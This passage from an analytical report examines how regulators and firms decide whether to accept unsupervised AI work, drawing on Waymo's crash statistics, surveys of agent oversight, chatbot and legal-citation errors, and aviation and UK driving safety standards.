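Those 65,000 miles gave almost no evidence of how safe the cars were. Human drivers have about 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets where Waymo operates, so they would have had an average of 0.13 over that distance. The supervised miles were more useful, but only for minor collisions, which are common enough to compare. Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that nobody had yet produced a fully satisfactory set of measures for comparing its cars with human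 drivers. It used an internal review to decide that the cars were ready.

The service then grew quickly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and that its driverless miles in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

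Evidence accumulated more slowly. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) found no reported injuries in the first million driverless miles. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as three injury crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate in Phoenix. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

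Acceptance therefore came more than three years before the demonstration. The crossing probably also came before the demonstration, but nobody can date it. Waymo's cars may already have been safer than human drivers when the Phoenix service opened, but the driverless record at that point could not have shown whether they were.

### What regulators asked for

No regulator set a maximum crash rate at any of these steps. Arizona asked companies to certify that their driverless cars could obey traffic laws and come to a safe stop if the system failed. Federal law required carmakers to certify their own vehicles against standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but those standards did not cover how well software drives.

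California asked for more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. To get a deployment permit, a company had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied they were safe. The state's utilities commission issues its own permits for carrying passengers, first as a pilot and then as a full service, and companies report their miles to it.

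California and the federal government also collect crash reports. Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes that cause any amount of damage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. It doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so its data alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

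Cruise's record shows that the crash rate had little influence on California's decisions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crashes per million miles in San Francisco.

| Drivers | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| People driving for Uber | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 995,000 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 461,000 | 58.6 |
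| Cruise, driverless deployment | 266,000 | 63.9 |

The driverless figures include very minor contacts that a person might not report, which makes the comparison with Uber unfair to both companies. Including those contacts doesn't explain why Cruise's rate was more than four times Waymo's, although the two companies may have driven at different times and on different streets. Cruise's rate was no better after the company moved from the pilot to deployment. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Two months later, a Cruise car dragged the injured pedestrian, and the company's driverless service ended.

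### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo publishes the number of crashes and a benchmark for how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77.

The benchmark starts with police reports from the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways and divides the number of crashes by the miles people drove on the remaining roads. Because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, Waymo then divides the human rate by 0.68. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

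Both rates count vehicles that crash, because when two human drivers collide, both have had a crash. Counting each collision once would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison, since the average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

Waymo's count of injury crashes includes any crash in which someone inside or outside the taxi was reported hurt, however slightly and whoever was to blame. It excludes crashes without contact with the Waymo car and those in which the car was properly parked. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,024. The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, assuming the human rate is exact and allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's count.

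The human benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty than chance. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected human crashes, because its benchmark is high, at 6.71 crashes per million miles. If the true rate were half that, the overall reduction in crashes would be about 76%. Removing only the correction for unreported crashes would make it 74%. With both changes, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer crashes than human drivers.

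Nearly half of the 183 crashes were probably not Waymo's fault. Rear-end collisions accounted for 88 of them, and an independent study suggests that the Waymo was usually the vehicle in front. Waymo had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

### An independent check

The independent study is Teoh and colleagues' *Rise of the machines*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The researchers removed trivial crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported ones to the human total. They read descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

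Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

| Measure | Waymo's miles | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury (Waymo) | 271 million | 82% | About 79% to 85% |
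| Crashes with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271 million | 95% | About 85% to 99% |
| Crashes a person would report (IIHS) | 50 million | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury (IIHS) | 50 million | 81% | 68% to 89% |

The two studies find similar reductions in injury crashes, but their underlying rates differ widely. Teoh and colleagues' human rate is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark, because they averaged over whole urban areas and did not correct for unreported crashes. Their rate for Waymo's cars is also less than half of the company's own figure, because they excluded minor incidents. Comparing Waymo's own figure with Teoh and colleagues' human rate would show a reduction of only 55%, but it would include slight injuries for Waymo's cars and not for human drivers.

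Part of the benefit arises because about half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't be the main explanation, because Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and its cars' airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

The human baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average driver doesn't prove a car is safe, since people could drive better than they do. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a sober, attentive driver. Nobody can calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

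Waymo's figures pool every version of its software and hardware since 2020. A strict assessor would restart the count with each version. Waymo argues that smaller samples would show less. Most of the miles are recent. About 92 million date from the first half of 2026, so new versions can now build up a meaningful record within months.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, provided a second measure by comparing liability claims. In its first study with Waymo, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The next study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

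Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars have better safety features, so the second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

Claims are closer than crash counts to what the break-even rule requires, because people usually claim against the party they think is at fault. A taxi hit from behind while waiting at a light would normally add nothing to Waymo's claim count. But the published results don't give the size of the claims, so they leave out the loss per error. People can also file injury claims long after a crash. Swiss Re did the work with Waymo.

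### What the miles can show about deaths

RAND based its mileage calculation on a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers all American roads. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. On the city streets Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of 0.022 per million miles, which gives about six involvements over the same distance. The second figure is higher partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars twice, and it more closely matches the way Waymo counts its own crashes.

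At the human rate, Waymo would be expected to have had six fatal crashes, which is too few for a firm comparison unless it had almost none. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would be below the human rate if it had no fatal crashes or one, but slightly above if it had two. Waymo doesn't publish its number of fatal crashes separately and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

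Waymo reports about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected. Because the same kinds of collision cause serious injuries and deaths, this is good but indirect evidence that its cars also kill fewer people. The estimate of six expected deaths may also be too high. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes kill fewer people.

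Fault matters more when the numbers are this small. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison doesn't include this crash, which happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas covered. But if crashes are counted regardless of fault, one like it could decide whether the result is statistically significant.

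### Why a good average did not settle acceptance

In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped school buses. Some happened after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them, and the company issued a recall in December. Such a recall usually means new software, and the cars can stay on the road. Federal investigators also opened an inquiry after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

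Construction zones caused more lasting trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into work sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo temporarily stopped freeway rides in California. Later, three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

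On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets to review its performance. Before the pause, it allowed freeway driving in five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt was the second there that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned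 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo could not have resolved the DMV's concern with the 82% figure. The figure excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. As a crash rate, it also excludes cases where a car enters a work zone without hitting anyone, however close it comes to the workers. The DMV objected that these incursions continued after Waymo had tried to fix the problem, and a systematic fault like this can affect the whole fleet.

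In July, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Smart Cities Dive reported that he also argued for judging the cars by data from millions of miles instead of by "a single viral video". That is a fair objection to a ban based on one clip, but a weaker one to this ban, because the DMV had evidence from a series of incidents, a recall and an earlier halt.

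The DMV's ban was also narrow, covering only the roads where the fault had appeared and leaving the rest of the service running. A clinic could similarly send patients with weak kidneys to a doctor and keep using System A for the rest. On November 18 Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Fortune*. The freeway restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Later in November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix.

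### What driving has that office work lacks

Waymo is easier to assess than other driverless-car companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the others publish few or no mileage figures. Without Tesla's mileage, for example, nobody can say whether its record in Austin is better or worse than that of human drivers. That record also comes from cars with an employee on board.

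Most office work lacks the data needed to compare an AI's error rate with a human's. A driverless car logs every mile, and a crash that injures someone is hard to miss. A law firm may know how many briefs it filed, but a misread case can go unnoticed for years if the other side misses it too. There is also no human baseline for such mistakes. The IIHS benchmark for human drivers draws on 900,000 crashes over 222 billion miles, while few employers count their staff's errors.

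Liability is also clearer for driverless cars than for AI used in offices. Waymo owns and runs its service, and with no driver to blame, an injured person knows whom to sue. The company therefore bears much of the cost of its software's mistakes and has a strong reason to find them. In an office, one company makes the model, another builds the product and a third uses it, and each may have a contract that passes the loss to someone else.

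Prescription renewals fall between the two. A pharmacy can count them as easily as Waymo counts miles, and Utah's insurance rule makes it clearer who pays. But the state has no record of how often doctors renew a drug they should have stopped. If Utah ends review based on a few hundred cases, it will be accepting the AI on little evidence, as Arizona did with Waymo. Arizona could later check the result against police reports, but Utah would have to start counting doctors' errors before it could make a similar check.

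## How firms decide: adoption data and incidents

Arizona and Utah decided publicly whether to let AI work unsupervised, but most employers make that decision privately. The evidence about employers therefore comes from surveys, interviews with engineers, and mistakes that reach a court or the press.

### What adoption surveys count

Many surveys count any use of AI, however minor. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms for the summer) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure counts a student who had a chatbot tidy an email the same as one who had it draft a brief.

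Most British financial firms use AI, but they rarely let it decide alone. About 75% of firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used AI, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that AI made fully autonomous decisions in only 2% of the uses these firms listed. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of uses, and 24% of those left critical or ambiguous decisions to people. The Stack adds that most models did work of "low materiality", such as jobs that affect few customers. These figures predate most of today's AI agents, and the two regulators are now updating them.

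The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to Banking Dive. That means about 58% of all the firms had autonomous agents. This is a share of firms, whereas the older 2% figure is a share of uses, so the gap between them doesn't measure a change over time. A bank with 49 supervised uses of AI and one autonomous agent that sorts emails would be among the 58%, even though only 2% of its uses were autonomous.

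Surveys that ask how much people check AI agents' work are more informative. The software company Dynatrace found in 2026 that about half of large enterprises' agent projects were still at the pilot stage or earlier, and that people verified 69% of the agents' decisions (cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its customers' agents and found that a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, according to Darwin AI.

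So roughly three in ten agent decisions or actions may go ahead without a person. The share for refunds or insurance claims may differ, because an action can be as small as opening a file, and almost half of the activity Anthropic studied was software engineering. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day would take about 80 irreversible ones, and a firm could keep the work of supervision small by having a person approve only those.

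### How firms limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the people surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Among these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the outputs of 74% of the systems for correctness. About half of the systems mainly served the company's own employees, who can spot mistakes before a customer sees them.

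These percentages are less precise than they look because respondents could skip questions. The 74% comes from 31 answers, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 59% to 89%. The sample also wasn't random, since the researchers found respondents through AI events, an online course and their own contacts. The 74% includes some checking done during development, so it isn't the share of systems under supervision.

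In the interviews, teams said they had put unreliable models to use mostly by limiting the damage a mistake could do. One agent can write bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and their changes must pass tests there before release. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. Under the break-even rule, halving the loss from each error is worth as much as halving the number of errors, and it is often easier.

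Testing was less rigorous. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. In the survey, only 39% compared their agent with existing software or staff, so most couldn't say whether it was better than the people who used to do the work. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its agent.

A later study of 12 companies, *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), found similar caution. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, the most advanced agents in regular use were at level 1 in seven companies, level 2 in four and level 3 in one. Software that works with less supervision is already on sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products, six of which have agents that can start work when an email arrives and finish it with nobody involved. A lack of suitable products is therefore probably not what keeps most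 firms from using agents unsupervised.

### The rules they use

Banks and insurers seldom publish the test that an AI system must pass before release. The nearest example in Pan and Arabzadeh's study is a team whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. A second AI scores its confidence in each output. Experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the team's other feedback, such as financial losses and delayed approvals, arrives late.

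Suppose such an agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and 2,000 go to experts because of low scores. The experts also check 400 of the other 8,000 and find four errors. The best estimate is that 80 of the 8,000 are wrong, but the true number could be from about 20 to 200. The firm could then decide whether to accept that many errors or send more cases to its experts.

*READY or Not* (2026) offers a formal method for making this choice. A firm sets a reliability target for the AI and its reviewers together, then looks for the cheapest form of oversight that meets it. The paper's example, an audit of clinical records, has a target of 76%, which is less than one nine. The same method would apply to a high-liability job, but the target would need to be much higher.

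| Rule | Example | What the firm has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Meet a target rate | Utah's prescription pilots | Disagreements in a set number of cases |
| Match the staff | Some of the 39% who compare their agent with an alternative | Both error rates on the same work |
| Cap the actions or the stakes | Agents that can read but not change a system | The most that one error can cost |
| Review a sample | The insurance-approval team | Errors in the sample |
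| Have a person approve everything | Lawyers' court filings | How many errors the person misses |
| Refuse | Anthropic on autonomous weapons | Nothing, if the firm relies on its own judgement |

A firm can limit what an agent does, or have someone approve all its work, without learning the agent's error rate. If the AI improves, the firm may not notice that it could relax these controls. This is one reason firms' acceptance of AI for high-liability work can come long after the AI is reliable enough to do it.

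### Air Canada and Klarna

Many firms first let AI speak to the public unsupervised in customer service. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later said that the airline didn't allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a British Columbia tribunal decision.

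Moffatt claimed $880. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also held that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another, Business Law Today reports. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, but it made it harder for companies to leave such losses with their customers.

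The payment itself gave Air Canada little reason to demand a more accurate chatbot. If the chatbot saved C$5 a conversation, the airline could afford one extra C$650 mistake in every 130 conversations. It could probably afford more, since few customers would pursue so small a claim. It could also have avoided this error without a more accurate model, by having the chatbot send all refund questions to staff.

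Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as a firm that replaced people with AI and then changed its mind. In its first month, in early 2024, its AI assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna started a pilot in which people help customers from home. It hoped these workers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents, and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

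But Klarna's AI kept handling two-thirds of inquiries, according to Customer Experience Dive, and ITPro noted that the change did not necessarily mean mass rehiring. By early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The change mainly affected who handled the remaining third and how easily customers could reach them. Customers had already received poorer service by the time Klarna paid for the new pilot.

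Siemiatkowski's remark about quality doesn't show how often the assistant was wrong. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat issues since the launch. That is encouraging, but customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to ask again. Moffatt, for example, learned of the chatbot's mistake only from Air Canada's employees.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers must answer for everything they file, so they should be among the most careful users of AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

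In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries (Vaquill, 2026). People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 158 of the lawyers' entries recorded a sum of money; the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

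Lawyers usually pay these penalties, but their clients can suffer too, because judges sometimes strike out the brief. Some errors are far more serious than others. In one appeal against a murder conviction, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

The sanctions have changed procedures more than the underlying rule, which is that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, however accurate the AI is. One federal appeals court made a sanctioned firm certify its filings for two years, while another considered a certification rule for everyone and rejected it. The American Bar Association said in an opinion that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but it gave no error rate at which lawyers can stop checking.

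The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools.

The fall may be smaller than it looks because decisions can take months to reach the database. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database had only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so about a quarter of the earlier decisions must have been added since. If a quarter of the decisions from the third quarter of 2026 were also still missing, the true figure would be about 500, and there would be no decline. Fewer would be missing if Charlotin now finds cases faster, which is possible.

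### Why a count of incidents is not an error rate

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how often AI is wrong. The number of recorded incidents is

uses × AI error rate × share of errors the user misses × share of those that someone else catches and records

The count falls if any of these four numbers falls. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides 955 American incidents by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives about one incident per 42,000 cases. Clio, which sells legal software, acknowledges that courts miss some invented citations and that many of the 40 million cases involved no AI. If people had used AI in 2% of the cases and courts had caught a tenth of the errors, the rate would be 500 times higher, or about one in 84 AI-assisted cases.

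The number of uses is also changing. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's count showing that employment lawsuits by people without a lawyer rose 49% in 2025. If AI-assisted filings rose by half while incidents fell by a fifth, incidents per filing would fall by almost half, and the incident count would understate the improvement.

Researchers can get a true error rate by running the AI themselves. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a larger share than a GPT-4o model from August 2024 did. The documents averaged about ten citations. At that length, about half of GPT-5.1's documents would contain at least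 one invented citation if the errors were independent.

This seems to contradict Charlotin's explanation that better models caused the decline. But GPT-5.1 came out about a year before the latest count, and many lawyers pay for better tools than the free ones in the test.

Counting can also work when researchers have all the documents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures what share of references in research papers match no known publication, then subtracts the share from before language models, when such references were ordinary mistakes. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025, in four collections with about 111 million references in all. Since the 111 million include earlier years, the rate for 2025 must be above 0.13%. That rate is a poor measure of how often a model invents a reference,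 because it includes papers written without AI and authors and editors have already had a chance to catch the errors.

### How well people catch AI's errors

A lawyer who finds an invented citation deletes it, and nobody else hears of it. The public record therefore consists almost entirely of errors that reviewers missed, and it can't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

The incidents do show some of the ways review fails. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities across eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI believed that it checked its own citations, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. In another case, lawyers who had cited fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases (Masnick 2026). Adding reviewers doesn't always help. A judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over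 one brief, although one of them said he had received it at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

Clio describes a brief in which 18 of the 19 citations are real. A lawyer who checked five at random would have a 26% chance of finding the fake one. Checking a sample is a good way to estimate how often a tool is wrong, but it can easily miss a particular error.

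Lawyers say they lack the time to check everything, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper behind Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's article. The usual fine may be too small to make them check. Suppose checking a brief costs $300 of a lawyer's time and half of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented citation. With a fine of $3,000, checking saves money only if courts catch more than a fifth of the bad briefs. The risk of suspension or of losing clients is probably a stronger reason to check.

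Software can already do some of this checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 82.8% of them. It caught every nonexistent case and 84% of the real cases that didn't support the claim, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack official page numbers. It also found more than ten mistakes that were already in the original briefs. These percentages don't include false alarms, which would take up a lawyer's time.

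If lawyers adopt such software, invented cases should disappear from filings faster than misused real ones, which are harder to spot. Charlotin's count could then fall sharply while many bad legal arguments still reached the courts.

### A developer's refusal

Sometimes the company that makes a model decides that no available safeguard is enough. In February 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive objected to the surveillance mainly as a threat to democratic values, and to the weapons because of reliability (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He wrote that today's leading models are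 "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary guardrails don't exist.

Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be vital for defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

The dispute was largely over who should judge reliability. Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions, but said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. A good estimate of the error rate would need information from both sides, because the developer may know more about how its model fails and the military knows more about the conditions in which it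 would use the weapon.

Anthropic refused even though the department had threatened to drop it as a supplier and label it a supply-chain risk. This makes the refusal more credible than a routine warning in a product's terms of use. The government later penalised the company, which planned to challenge the penalties in court, according to TechCentral.ie. Amodei's statement gave no error rate or test that would change Anthropic's position, so a forecaster can infer that the company thought its models fell short in February 2026, but not by how much.

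## What regulators' rules require

Regulators usually have to tell companies in advance what they must prove, whereas Anthropic could refuse to supply the Department of War without naming an error rate it would accept. Regulators set a maximum failure rate, require performance at least as good as a competent person's, or require a documented process for finding and controlling errors. Utah's minimum agreement rates and the FDA's pass marks for IDx-DR are numerical requirements, but the best-known one comes from aviation.

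### Aviation's one in a billion

American and European regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once per billion flight hours at most. They derived the number from accident records. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. The allowance for each one is therefore

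(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so the aircraft as a whole may have a catastrophic failure once in 10 million hours. Less severe failures have looser limits. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload but leaves the aircraft controllable, may happen once in 100,000 hours.

An AI agent that did ten tasks an hour with five nines of reliability would fail about once in 10,000 hours. If each failure could destroy an aircraft, that would be 100,000 times too often.

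No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the design. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if 1% of failures affect both computers at once, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, 100 times the limit. Engineers therefore spend most of their effort showing that the parts are independent. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

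This method works for hardware because engineers know how often parts wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and regulators don't ask for its failure probability. They require a development process that is stricter when a failure would do more harm, so even aviation's famous number depends on a process rule wherever software is involved. Under DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, developers of the most critical code must trace every requirement to the code and its tests. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) adds that the standard requires software to behave deterministically, meaning it does the same thing every time in the same conditions.

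Learned systems fit neither method well. A neural network's ability to recognise a runway comes from millions of numbers set during training, not from lines of code written for that purpose. Processing a single image runs almost all of the network's code, so a test that covers all the code shows very little. A second network doesn't provide much independence if it learned from similar pictures.

Engineers can avoid the problem by using a learned system only where its failure would not be catastrophic, or by having conventional software monitor it. This helps explain why PilotEye, the leading candidate for a first European approval, only gives warnings to the crew, who still keep watch through the window.

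### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers will use the principles to decide whether a car can drive safely and legally by itself.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles for consultation in June 2026. They include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which reposts parliamentary correspondence.

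The standard is set above the level of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had also considered requiring self-driving cars to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. An earlier government instead proposed the standard of a careful and competent driver, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents thought it was too low for a machine that never gets tired.

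The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets such a target, crash rates vary by road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help with the first decision. The objection about scale is strong. Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year over about 330 billion miles, so by the 3/n rule a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse than average. Showing that they matched a careful driver, whose rate would be lower, would take even more miles.

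The draft therefore defines careful driving by behaviour. Britain's driving test agency has helped adapt the framework its examiners use for human drivers to self-driving cars, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test. The Dutch test would compare the car with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

This approach identifies faults that a crash rate doesn't show. Waymo's cars drove into closed work zones and tried to pass highway patrol cars at a time when they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Under the British draft, Waymo's cars would have fallen short on temporary road restrictions and on dealing with emergency services.

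But the department also assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will have the same safety record. A driving test works for people because someone who handles ten junctions well can probably handle the eleventh, but a car's software may handle thousands and still fail in a situation that no examiner would think to test. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the government to report every year on how safe the cars are in use, so crash figures will still matter after approval.

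### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

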